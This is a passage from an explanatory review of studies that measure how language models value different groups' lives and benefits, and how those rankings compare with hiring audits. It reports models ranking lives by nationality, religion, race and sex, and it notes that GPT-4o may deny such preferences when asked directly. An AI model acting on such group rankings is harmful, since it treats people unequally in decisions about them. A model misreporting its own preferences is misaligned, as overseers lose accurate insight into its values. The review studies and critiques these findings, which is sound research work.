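9. Germans
10. Britons
11. Americans

The order closely follows average income, with the poorest countries at the top. GPT-4o may have been responding to poverty or need more than to nationality. In a separate test of religions, it treated one atheist life as equal to about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

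Arctotherium reads the original chart as showing a Nigerian life valued at roughly 20 American ones, but that ratio is uncertain. When the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the published code and the original wording, one Japanese life equaled 6.2 American lives instead of ten, and one Nigerian life equaled about 12. Mazeika reported nearly identical rates across the team's own runs, so the difference may come from a change in setup. For instance, nostalgebraist read the probability of each answer directly instead of counting repeated answers.

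### Race and sex in newer models

In October 2025, Arctotherium ran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models and added the categories of race, sex and immigration status. The main results for race and sex were:

| Model | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A white life equals 1/8 of a Black life or 1/18 of a South Asian life | Women above men |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 white lives equal 8 Black lives or 5.9 South Asian lives | A man equals about 2/3 of a woman |
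| GPT-5 | A white life equals 1/20 of a nonwhite life, with the other groups almost equal | Women above men, with a small premium for non-binary people |
| GPT-5 Mini | White lives valued less, with clear differences among the other groups | A woman equals 4.35 men |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost the same as GPT-5 | Women above men |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Almost the same as GPT-5 | Non-binary people first, then women, then men |
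| Grok 4 Fast | Close to equal | Close to equal |

Race made a much larger difference than sex. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued one woman as much as about 1.5 men, but one Black person as much as about 12 white people. The models also ranked the nonwhite groups differently. The two Claude models distinguished between all of them, while GPT-5 valued them almost equally. Arctotherium tested race and sex separately, so the results don't cover combinations such as Black men or white women.

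Models from competing companies rank groups similarly, which suggests a shared cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

Grok 4 Fast is the exception. Arctotherium believes that its developer, xAI, made it egalitarian on purpose, but only because the result matches the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk. Changing a model's preferences on purpose is at least possible. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

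### Two labels for the same people

The immigration results raise doubts about what the method measures, because Claude Haiku 4.5 valued the same people very differently depending on the label. It valued "undocumented immigrants" the most, more than 40 times as much as native-born Americans. It valued "illegal aliens" less than any other category except agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

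GPT-5 had a similar but smaller gap. It valued one legal immigrant as much as about 33 ICE agents and one illegal alien as much as about three, a ratio of 11 to 1. It valued undocumented immigrants about as much as legal ones.

These gaps can't reflect a consistent value placed on the people concerned. More likely, the models react to a label's tone, which they could learn from the kinds of text it appears in. "Illegal alien" is a hostile term that writers who care about immigrants' welfare tend to avoid.

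The same could be true of "white" and "man", at least in part. One reader of Arctotherium's results predicted that an "American with German ancestry" would do much better than a "white" person, and that mothers and fathers would be closer in value than women and men. Testing such pairs would show how much of the race and sex gaps comes from the labels. Labels could still affect real decisions, because real prompts contain them too, but the direction of the effect might change when a prompt describes the same person in other words.

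### Saving lives or hearing good news

Nostalgebraist's main objection was that a model may not understand the question as a choice about who lives. The model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, but isn't told that the people in the other option will die. It might treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one.

An answer from GPT-4o-mini prompted this suspicion. Given a choice between saving a Muslim person from a terminal illness and receiving $30, the model had a 68% chance of choosing the money. Its explanation was that the money would benefit it directly, with no indication that choosing it meant letting the person die. Mazeika could not reproduce this result and found a probability above 95% of saving the person. When nostalgebraist tried again, the result varied between attempts. Both agreed that options involving money ranked near the bottom overall.

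Nostalgebraist then rewrote the prompts to spell out the cost. Instead of choosing between 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims saved, the model had to choose between 600 Christians saved while 500 Muslims die, and the reverse. GPT-4o's exchange rates became much smaller:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | With the deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
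| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order stayed the same in both sets of groups. But one Nigerian life was now equal to about two American lives, not 12.

Mazeika replied that the experiment was meant to compare states of the world, and that a prompt that spells out the deaths describes different states, so the utilities need not match exactly. Adding that the people "would otherwise die" had earlier made little difference to the size of the utilities. Mazeika also argued that this phrase makes clear enough that the model can save only one group. Nostalgebraist answered that, judging by the released code, the published chart came from prompts without the phrase, and that if the original question had already made the trade-off clear, spelling it out should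 not have shrunk the gaps so much.

Nostalgebraist and Mazeika also disagreed about whether preferring good news would be a bias at all. Nostalgebraist gave the example of someone being cured of malaria. This is simply good news in Nigeria, where malaria is common. In the US, where it is very rare, the news also implies that someone caught it, which might mean an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives less. Mazeika pointed out that the experiment specified only a terminal illness, which people die of everywhere. That reply seems right about the malaria example, but it doesn't explain the effect of the new wording.

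Spelling out the deaths may also have drawn more attention to the numbers. This would raise a in the formula and lower the exchange rate, even if the model's preference between one person from each group stayed the same. Comparing the fitted curves under both wordings would show whether this happened.

In their own robustness checks, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos, rephrased the question, relabeled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, but exchange rates can change a lot even when utilities correlate strongly across many varied outcomes. If the gap between countries A and B in the earlier example fell from 1.15 to 0.69, the exchange rate would fall from ten to four, but the correlation across hundreds of outcomes would hardly change because their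 utilities range from about −3 to 3.

### Quick answers and reasoning

In the same discussion, Mazeika said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1". Mazeika compared the results without and with reasoning to the quick and deliberate systems of human thinking, and accepted that a model has no single utility function. Mazeika gave no figures in the comment, so it is unclear how much of the gap between groups remains or whether their order changes.

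If the effect is large, the published rankings mainly describe models' snap judgments. Software that makes urgent medical or military decisions might rely on such judgments to save time. But reasoning models have become cheap, and a developer would have good reason to use one when lives are at stake.

### Reruns on models from 2026

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted new utilities for seven models without reasoning. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, so these models' answers were also highly consistent. The options saved up to 60 people from a country. The three highest-ranked options for every model saved 60 people, and the three lowest saved one:

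| Model | Countries in the three highest options | Countries in the three lowest options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Kenya, Ethiopia, DR Congo | Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan |
| Kimi K2.5 | Eswatini, DR Congo, Tanzania | North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Russia |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Indonesia, Bangladesh, Vietnam | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Turkmenistan |
| GLM-5.1 | Nigeria, Sudan, Ethiopia | Norway, Saudi Arabia, Germany |
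| MiMo V2.5 Pro | DR Congo, Sudan, Yemen | Russia, Germany, United States |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Bangladesh, Yemen, Sudan | Saudi Arabia, Russia, Maldives |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | DR Congo, Ethiopia, Yemen | Finland, Norway, United Kingdom |

The top of the ranking resembles GPT-4o's, with poorer countries in Africa and Asia ahead. The bottom is more mixed, with Saudi Arabia and Russia each appearing there for five of the seven models and the US for only one. This doesn't contradict GPT-4o's published order, which includes neither Saudi Arabia nor Russia. The low ranks of Russia, Saudi Arabia and North Korea suggest that a government's reputation may reduce the value models place on its citizens' lives, in addition to any effect of wealth.

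The results for religion were less consistent. Saving one Christian ranked among the three lowest options for six of the seven models, which fits GPT-4o's ranking. For DeepSeek V3.2, however, saving 1,000 Christians ranked highest of all 168 options and saving one Christian ranked third lowest. Saving 1,000 atheists and saving one atheist were also near opposite ends. The number of people saved clearly affected this model's ranking more than their religion did. Which religion ranked first also depended partly on that number, which a single exchange rate between religions would not show.

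Placing the question inside another task can also change the results. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between 50 outcomes. In one version, the models saw only the question. In the others, they made the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They could reason briefly before answering.

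The overall order of the 50 outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Of the six categories, the correlation was lowest, at 0.88, for outcomes about human life, which were preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions. If a model always ranked preventing deaths above adding years but ordered the regions at random in each context, the correlation would still average about 0.75, so the order of the regions could have changed a good deal even with a correlation of 0.88. The models also differed widely, with a lowest correlation between any two contexts of 0.96 for Claude and 0.42 for Qwen.

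Trhlik and colleagues also report that the exchange rate for a typical pair of outcomes was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. This figure can't serve as a margin of error for GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate, because it covers all kinds of outcomes, including money and animals, and is a ratio of two utilities, not a number of lives read from a logarithmic curve. It does show that how strong a model's preferences are depends on what the model is doing when it chooses. Because the models could reason, it also suggests that reasoning doesn't make the results stable across contexts. But the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning brings the rates closer to one, as Mazeika reported.

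Models can also favor one group over another in a more realistic setting. In a scenario from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, had to choose between a residential zone with public housing and a wealthier one. It chose the zone with public housing in 86% of runs. This is consistent with favoring poorer countries, but it doesn't measure how many residents of one zone the model would trade for one resident of the other.

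### Whether the rankings influence what models do

Another dispute was over whether a model's choice between two lettered options reveals anything about its behavior. Mazeika and colleagues had also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Nostalgebraist objected that a model can tell that no painting is burning, so its answer is still only a statement about what it would do. Mazeika replied that what a language model says is effectively what it does.

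Zhou and Ackerman tested this by telling a model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the reward preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. A direct appeal to try hard did improve the work, which won 76.8% of comparisons with work done without the appeal.

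The utilities therefore don't seem to be goals that models work toward. But the experiment measured effort on unrelated tasks, and many of the paired rewards differed in the number of people saved as well as the group. A model that doesn't write better essays to save Kenyans could still favor them when asked to decide who gets help.

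## How models rank groups when choosing who receives a benefit

Arctotherium tested race and sex only separately. Sainath's *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (2026) tested them in combination, using a question closer to hiring. Three small open models chose which of two groups should receive the same improvement in one of eight policy areas, including employment. All three ranked white men last. Among the eight combinations of race and gender, all three ranked Black women first.

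### How Sainath collected the choices

The models were the post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared 15 groups: men, women, four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans), the eight combinations of race and gender, and "people in general" as a baseline. The other seven policy areas were healthcare, education, housing, criminal justice, financial services, mental health and access to technology.

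Sainath asked the models to choose between the groups in each of the 105 possible pairs, using three wordings and both orders. Sainath took the probabilities each model gave to "A" and "B" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to 100%, rather than having the model write an answer. This produces a preference even if the model would have declined to choose or called the groups equal.

The utilities come from the same kind of Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, with the baseline set at 0 and every variance at 1. When two groups are 1 point apart, a language model picks the higher one about 76% of the time. When they are 2 points apart, it does so about 92% of the time. The prompts never vary how many people benefit, so they can't be used to calculate exchange rates.

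The models had a strong position bias. On average, Qwen gave option A a probability of 66%, Llama 76% and Mistral 79%. Averaging the results from both orders completely removes this bias if being option A adds the same number of points to every probability, but that can't be true for the strongest preferences. Llama's utilities imply a 93% chance of choosing Black women over white men, and adding its average 26-point advantage for option A would bring that above 100%. The ranking of the groups should still be reliable, but the sizes of the largest gaps are less certain.

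### The shared ranking

Llama's utilities were:

| | Women | Gender not stated | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.41 |
| Hispanic | −0.46 | −0.56 | −1.08 |
| Asian | −0.80 | −0.99 | −1.40 |
| White | −1.20 | −1.53 | −1.93 |
| Race not stated | −0.19 | 0 (baseline) | −1.34 |

In Llama, Black women rank 1.31 points above white women, and Black men rank 1.52 points above white men. Women rank 0.52 to 0.73 points above men of the same race. Because the racial gap is larger, Black men rank above white women, by 0.79 points. They also rank above white women in Mistral, by 0.81 points, and in Qwen, by 2.00.

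The three models' rankings correlate at 0.93 to 0.97. Qwen had much larger gaps, with utilities from +0.63 for Black women to −3.48 for white men. Mistral ranked "people in general" first, followed by Black people and then Black women. (The paper's text puts Black women at 0.00 in Mistral, but its chart and its other calculations give −0.28.)

Sainath also fitted utilities for each policy area but doesn't report the values for employment. The rankings in different areas correlate at 0.87 on average for Qwen, 0.82 for Llama and 0.79 for Mistral, and no two areas correlate below 0.65. The employment ranking is therefore probably similar to the overall one, though groups with close utilities could easily be in a different order.

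### Why the separate gaps don't add up

To test whether race and gender simply add together, Sainath calculated an intersectional residual for each combination:

residual = utility of the combined group − (utility of the gender + utility of the race − baseline)

In Llama, the separate values for men (−1.34) and white people (−1.53) add up to −2.87. White men rank last, but their actual utility is −1.93, which is higher than that sum by a residual of 0.94.

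Adding the separate gender and race gaps also overestimates the gap between the top and bottom combinations. Llama's gaps are 1.15 between women and men and 1.63 between Black and white people, which add up to 2.78. The actual gap between Black women and white men is 2.04, so the sum is more than a third too large. The overestimate is 26% for Qwen and 40% for Mistral.

Much of the difference comes from the word "men" on its own. Llama's gender gap is 1.15 when the prompt doesn't mention race, but at most 0.73 within any racial group. A policy that benefits "men" may sound like deliberate favoritism, while "Hispanic men" also draws attention to ethnicity. Sainath offers another explanation, that men's groups rank near the bottom and so have more room to move toward the middle. That doesn't fit Black men, who rank high in Llama but have a residual of 0.84, compared with 0.52 for White women,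 who rank much lower.

All 24 residuals (eight combinations in three models) are positive, but this depends on the baseline. If Llama had ranked "people in general" 0.6 points lower, about level with Hispanic people, its residuals for all four groups of women would be negative. The overestimate of the gap would not change, because the baseline cancels out.

Sainath warns that auditing race and gender separately will exaggerate the gap between the most and least favored groups. This applies to audits that use labels such as "men" or "white people" on their own. In most hiring audits, every name signals both race and gender. If such an audit covers Black and white men and women equally, the average race gap and the average gender gap add up exactly to the gap between two groups that differ in both race and gender. In An and colleagues' GPT-3.5 scores, for example, women led by about 0.45 points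 and Black candidates trailed by about 0.07, so Black women led white men by 0.38.

The intersectional effect is small in Llama's utilities. The race gap is 1.31 among women and 1.52 among men, a difference of 0.21. Wang and colleagues also found no significant interaction between being Black and being female in the hiring choices they studied, and concluded that the two effects are additive. This is compatible with Sainath's residuals because the two studies define the separate effects differently.

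### The ranking before post-training

Sainath repeated the experiment on the base version of each model. The order of the groups was nearly the same as after post-training, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but the distance between the top and bottom groups was much smaller:

| Model | Distance before post-training | Distance after | Increase | Implied chance of choosing top over bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
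| Qwen | 1.13 | 4.12 | 3.6 times | From 79% to 99.8% |
| Mistral | 0.29 | 2.15 | 7.3 times | From 58% to 94% |
| Llama | 0.34 | 2.04 | 5.9 times | From 59% to 93% |

Sainath concludes that the ranking comes from the training text and that post-training amplifies it. Sainath suggests this is because more text argues for the interests of marginalized groups than for those of dominant ones, but did not examine the text. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) found little stereotyping by race and gender combined in either base or post-trained models. They suggest that developers may already have put some safety training into the base versions, in which case base models would not show the effect of ordinary training text alone.

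Evidence from hiring choices is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that base models, including those of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also leaned slightly toward Black and female candidates on average. But in Bone and colleagues' audit, the base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 favored white names, so the order Sainath found does not hold for all base models.

The increase after post-training may partly reflect a general change in how models answer. Post-trained models are better at following an instruction to pick A or B, and their choices fit the utility model more closely. If they also became more decisive about choices unrelated to demographics, some of the increase would be unrelated to race or gender. Sainath doesn't report whether they did.

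Post-training may also increase the influence of demographics less when the prompt describes a candidate's background. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, race, gender and age together explained 1.5% of the variation in callback rates for base models and 1.6% after post-training. The share explained by how well candidates' job titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy rose from 9.3% to 16.5%.

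### A direction that predicts utility

Sainath also looked for the ranking in the models' activations:

1. Write 25 neutral sentences about each group, such as "A Black woman walks to the grocery store".
2. Run the model on them and average the activations at each layer, which gives one list of numbers per group.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts each group's utility from its list. The regression weights define a utility direction.
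4. Leave out one group at a time, refit the regression and predict the missing group's utility.

At the best layer, the predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in utility for Qwen, 78% for Llama and 62% for Mistral, although the sentences had nothing to do with policy. These figures are probably optimistic because Sainath chose the best layer after testing all of them, and because the groups overlap. For example, when the regression leaves out Black women, it is still fitted to data on Black men, Black people and women.

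The utility direction partly aligns with gender. Sainath defined a gender direction as the average for the four groups of women minus the average for the four groups of men. Its cosine similarity with the utility direction was 0.50 for Qwen, 0.48 for Llama and 0.37 for Mistral, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions. For race, the similarity was 0.03 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral. It was 0.22 for Qwen, although it is given as below 0.07 in the paper's introduction and conclusion.

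From this, Sainath infers that removing information about race would probably leave the ranking intact, while removing information about gender would disrupt it. This is doubtful, because race affects the ranking more than gender does. The race direction was the line along which the four racial groups differed most, which could, for instance, mainly separate Asian people from everyone else rather than white people from Black people. Subtracting the white average from the Black average would have matched the gender method more closely. Karvonen and Marks defined the race direction that way in their hiring experiment, and removing it together with the gender direction nearly eliminated the race gaps.

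The gender direction also correlates with the residuals at −0.95 to −0.97, which Sainath presents as the central geometric finding. The activations add little beyond the gender labels, because every group of men has a larger residual than any group of women in the same model. Coding the groups as 1 for women and 0 for men gives a correlation of about −0.95 with Llama's residuals.

### Group labels and individual applicants

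A model deciding who should get better healthcare or help finding work has a reason to consider who needs it most. Sainath calls the ranking compensatory because it mostly reverses the groups' real-world advantages, and compares it to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Choosing Black women over white men could be a judgment about need, but that judgment gives no reason to prefer a Black woman over a white man with the same resume.

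The explicit labels may also lead models to give the answer that seems most socially acceptable. Weeber and colleagues tested this explanation with eleven models, including the Mistral and Llama models from Sainath's study. In one task, a landlord decided how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. On a five-point scale, human participants rated trans women 0.21 points lower than cisgender men, the reference group, while the post-trained Mistral rated them 0.15 points higher.

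The same models still leaned toward stereotypes on BBQ's ambiguous questions. When they continued the openings of Wikipedia articles, they wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues conclude that the favorable ratings don't reflect a general preference for marginalized groups. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the group labels, because the other tests can also name groups openly and they involve quite different tasks.

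Sainath tried to rule out the possibility that the model was reacting to keywords by replacing the labels with descriptions. Black women became "females from a community that faces both racial and gender-based barriers", and white men became "majority-group males who statistically hold the most corporate leadership positions". The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.66 to 0.74, with the same groups at the top and bottom. But the descriptions identify who is disadvantaged even more explicitly than the labels do, so the wording itself could lead the model to produce the same order.

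Small models and forced choices are less of a concern for the two ends of the ranking. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, rate one applicant at a time from 0 to 100. The prompts stated each applicant's race, gender and education but kept finances or work history the same. Black women with degrees received the highest average ratings and white men without degrees the lowest:

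| Setting | Gap between these groups | Average advantage for Black applicants | Average advantage for women | Average advantage for a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2.94 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.54 |
| Hiring | 3.66 | 1.14 | 0.37 | 2.13 |
| Rental housing | 3.56 | 1.62 | 0.72 | 1.22 |

In hiring, the degree accounts for more than half of the gap, while race and gender together account for about 1.5 points out of 100. The applicants had eight years of relevant experience and met every essential requirement, and their average rating was nearly 95. Because the ratings were already so close to the maximum, they could understate a preference that would matter more for weaker applicants.

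## Whether hiring gaps match the group rankings

Most chat models released since 2024 favor the same groups in hiring audits as in the group rankings, but the embedding models contradict the rankings. The order of the groups only partly matches, and the preferences are much weaker in hiring. It is also unclear whether the utilities behind the rankings guide a model's decisions at all.

### Models that appear on both sides

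Six models, or close relatives of them, have both a published group ranking and a result in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. Llama's ranking comes from Sainath's question about who should receive a benefit, and the others come from Arctotherium's question about whose lives to save. "N.s." means not significant, and "weak" means no longer significant after correcting for testing many models.

| Model | Race in the ranking | Race gap in hiring | Gender in the ranking | Gender gap in hiring |
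|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black people 1.63 utility points above white people | Black by 3.01 | Women 1.15 utility points above men | Women by 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One Black life equals about 12 white lives | Black by 0.70 | One woman equals about 1.5 men | Women by 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | One nonwhite life equals roughly 20 white lives | Black by 1.04 | Women above men | Women by 2.12 |
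| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One nonwhite life equals roughly 20 white lives | Black by 0.37 (weak) | Women above men | Women by 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok (4 Fast in the ranking, 4.1 Fast in hiring) | Close to equal | Black by 0.40 (weak) | Close to equal | No result |
| GPT-5 family (GPT-5 Mini in the ranking, GPT-5.4-mini in hiring) | White people valued less | Black by 0.14 (n.s.) | One woman equals 4.35 men | Men by 0.11 (n.s.) |

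For the four models where the hiring results and the group rankings come from the same version, both favor the same racial group, though Gemini's racial gap in hiring could be due to chance. The gender results match for three of the four, and Gemini's gender gap in hiring is practically zero.

This is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because all thirteen later models in the hiring audit lean toward Black names and every ranking in the table except Grok's puts white people below Black people. Claude's ranking therefore matches DeepSeek's hiring decisions just as well as it matches Claude's own.

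Comparing models is a stronger test, and in this small group, those with more lopsided rankings don't have larger hiring gaps. Grok valued the races almost equally, while Gemini valued a nonwhite life about 20 times as much as a white one, yet their hiring gaps are nearly identical. GPT-5 Mini favored women the most in the rankings, but GPT-5.4-mini showed no preference for them in hiring. Both comparisons use different model versions for the rankings and the hiring results, so they don't rule out a link.

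Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on resumes that stated each candidate's race and gender, and both models favored women. GPT-5.4-mini may show no gender gap because it is a newer version, or because a name is a weaker signal of gender than an explicit statement.

Two other models in the hiring audit, GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1, allow a looser comparison. Zhou and Ackerman measured how both models valued the lives of people from different countries. GLM-5.1 ranked people from three African countries highest and had the second-largest hiring gap in favor of Black names. GPT-5.4 mini ranked people from three Asian countries highest and had no significant hiring gap. A link between rankings and hiring could explain these results, but nationality is not the same as race, and two models could easily fit this pattern by chance.

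The three embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's audit instead favored white men's names over Black men's in all 27 tests. All three are derived from Mistral 7B. In Sainath's benefit study, a version of Mistral 7B ranked Black men 1.44 points above white men, and the overall order of the groups was nearly the same before post-training. Closely related models can thus favor opposite groups when one compares texts and the other answers a question. The choice of names may explain part of the contradiction, since the embedding models' overall preference for white names reversed when the names were equally common.

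### The order of the four groups

Three experiments rank Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The table shows each group's position relative to white men. The units differ, so only the order is comparable across columns.

| Group | GPT-3.5's resume scores (points out of 100) | Hiring choices of 20 models (log-odds) | Llama's benefit choices (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +0.206 | +2.04 |
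| White women | +0.223 | +0.131 | +0.73 |
| Black men | −0.303 | +0.093 | +1.52 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column comes from An and colleagues' scoring audit. The second comes from Wang and colleagues, who estimated an effect of 0.131 for being female, 0.093 for being Black, and an additional −0.017 for being both. The value for Black women is the sum of all three. The third column shows Sainath's results for Llama. The other two models in that study ranked these four groups in the same order.

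GPT-3.5's resume scores agree with the benefit ranking on four of the six pairs of groups. In both, Black women rank above every other group, and white women rank above white men. The other two pairs conflict because Black men come last in the resume scores but second in the benefit ranking.

Agreement on four pairs could easily happen by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four groups, nine match any given order on at least four pairs, so a random order would do as well 37.5% of the time.

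The second column comes closer to the benefit ranking, matching it on five of six pairs. A random order would match at least that many about 17% of the time. The 20 models also include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two of the three in the benefit study, although the published intersectional estimates pool all 20. White men rank last in both columns, so Black men are no longer behind them.

But these resumes stated race and gender outright, so the result doesn't show how the models would treat Black men's names. An and colleagues used names, and most of the models they tested penalized Black men. The later audits by Gao and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks report race and gender separately, so their averages could hide a similar penalty, at least where the race gap is small.

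### Whether race matters more than gender

The only conflict left in the second comparison is between Black men and white women. If the effects of race and gender roughly add together, Black men rank above white women when the race gap is larger than the gender gap, and below them when it is smaller.

In the rankings of lives, race matters far more. Since utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved, logarithms give a fairer comparison than the raw exchange rates. For Claude Haiku 4.5:

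race gap / sex gap ≈ ln(12.5) / ln(1.5) ≈ 2.53 / 0.41 ≈ 6

This assumes that the number of people saved influences the model's choices equally in both tests. In hiring, Claude's race gap is only 1.7 times its gender gap.

DeepSeek V3.1 shows the reverse in hiring. Its preference for women (2.12 points) is about twice its preference for Black names (1.04 points), and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The other three models with the same version in both the hiring results and the group rankings don't show this reversal.

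The wider hiring evidence suggests, but only weakly, that race gaps are larger than gender gaps. Of the twelve later models for which Gao and colleagues measured both gaps, seven have a larger race gap and five a larger gender gap. The seven include all four models from 2026, although GPT-5.4-mini's gaps are both close to zero. Karvonen and Marks found a larger race gap in all seven of their models when the prompt included Meta's details. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, the average advantage for women was about 50% larger than the advantage for Black candidates.

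### How the sizes compare

Llama 3.1 8B allows the most direct comparison of size, because its benefit utilities translate into choice probabilities. With every variance at 1, the probability of choosing Black people over white people is:

Φ((0.10 − (−1.53)) / √2) = Φ(1.15) ≈ 88%

In hiring, Llama's callback gap is 3.01 points in favor of Black names. If Llama had to choose between the two names whenever it gave both copies of a resume the same answer, and chose each name equally often, the Black name would win 51.5% of all pairs.

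That makes the mismatch look larger than it is, because most applications get the same result under either name and so add nothing to the callback gap. The discordant pairs, in which only one of the two names passes, provide a better comparison.

Suppose that a resume has odds of e^q of getting a yes under a white name and e^(q+n) under a Black name. Here q reflects the resume and n is the effect of the name. If p(W) and p(B) are the corresponding probabilities, the expected ratio of the two kinds of discordant pair is:

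(Black yes, white no) / (white yes, Black no) = p(B)(1 − p(W)) / [p(W)(1 − p(B))] = e^(q+n) / e^q = e^n

The ratio depends only on the effect of the name, because the quality of the resume cancels out. In a forced choice between the two copies, the odds of choosing the Black name would also be e^n, so the ratio is comparable with the odds implied by the utilities.

| Model | Pairs favoring the Black name | Pairs favoring the white name | Ratio | Black share |
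|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,183 | 1,460 | 1.50 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 571 | 404 | 1.41 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1,234 | 985 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 881 | 786 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,016 | 926 | 1.10 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 904 | 871 | 1.04 | 51% |

Llama's benefit utilities imply odds of about 7 to 1 in favor of Black people, but its hiring decisions imply odds of only 1.5 to 1. On the log scale, the hiring preference is about a fifth as strong (0.40 compared with 1.95). The true effect of race on hiring could be somewhat larger, because some names may help or hurt candidates for reasons unrelated to race, which would pull the hiring odds toward 1 to 1.

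The ratio also changes how the models compare. Claude Haiku 4.5's callback gap is less than a quarter of Llama's because it has far fewer discordant pairs, but those pairs split almost as unevenly. Of the thirteen later models, Gemma 4 31B has the most uneven split, with 65% of its discordant pairs favoring the Black name, still far below 88%.

The exchange rates don't allow the same comparison, because a rate of 20 to 1 doesn't mean that a model would choose a Black applicant 20 times as often.

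### Why the preference is weaker in hiring

The two kinds of experiment differ in several ways at once. Some studies fall in between, which helps separate the possible causes:

| Task | What indicates the group | What the model knows about merit | Share favoring the Black or marginalized side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's choice of who gets a benefit | Label | Nothing | 88% |
| Bhargava and colleagues' hiring choice, six models | Stated identity | The candidates are equal | 56% to 79% |
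| Wang and colleagues' choice of resume, 20 models | Stated identity | Two different resumes | About 52% if equally qualified |
| Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no decision, thirteen later models | Name | One profile | 51% to 65% of discordant pairs |

These shares come from different models, and many of the pairs Bhargava and colleagues used also differed in gender or age. Still, the shares make some explanations more plausible than others.

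Explicit labels probably strengthen the preference. Tamkin and colleagues found much smaller effects in Claude 2.0 when only a name indicated race and gender. In a further experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi separated the label's influence from that of other parts of the prompt and identified the label as the main cause of the differences in their models' ratings. But labels can't be the only factor, because the resumes in the third row also stated race and the preference was still slight.

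The same row shows that the forced choice doesn't fully explain the difference. The models had to pick one of two candidates, as in the benefit study, but chose the Black candidate only about 52% of the time when qualifications were equal. That estimate may be somewhat too low, because it pools models with different tendencies and can't adjust for every difference between resumes. But these problems seem unlikely to shrink a preference from 88% to 52%.

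A third possibility is that the contents of the resume outweigh the name. They do in most individual decisions, which is why callback gaps are small. But this doesn't explain the split among discordant pairs, where the effect of the resume cancels out. Resumes could account for the weaker preference only if their contents reduced the effect of race on the model's decisions, rather than just outweighing it. Salinas de León and colleagues saw something like this when adding relevant numbers to a prompt made racial gaps disappear.

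The most plausible reason for such a change is that models judge need in the benefit question and merit in the hiring question. The second row of the table fits this explanation. When the candidates are exactly equal, merit can't settle the choice, and the group preference has more influence.

Wang and colleagues also found that the hiring advantage for women and Black candidates grows with skill. The advantage averaged 0.119 in log-odds for women and 0.079 for Black candidates, and each standard deviation of additional skill increased it by 0.129 and 0.118, respectively. The advantage would therefore be roughly zero for candidates one standard deviation below average skill and at least twice the average for those one standard deviation above. Post-training more than tripled the effect of skill on the advantage for both groups.

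When candidates listed no work experience, which also hid their skills, the advantage for women fell from 0.136 to 0.096. If the models had used gender to fill in missing information in women's favor, the advantage should have grown. The models still treat the groups differently, but much of the difference comes from rewarding the same skills differently depending on the group.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how strongly a direction associated with expertise appeared in models' activations during a hiring task. Neither the expertise scores nor the hiring rates differed significantly by race or gender. This supports the distinction between merit and need. A model might favor Black people when distributing benefits without representing a Black applicant as more competent. A test with more applicants could still reveal a small difference.

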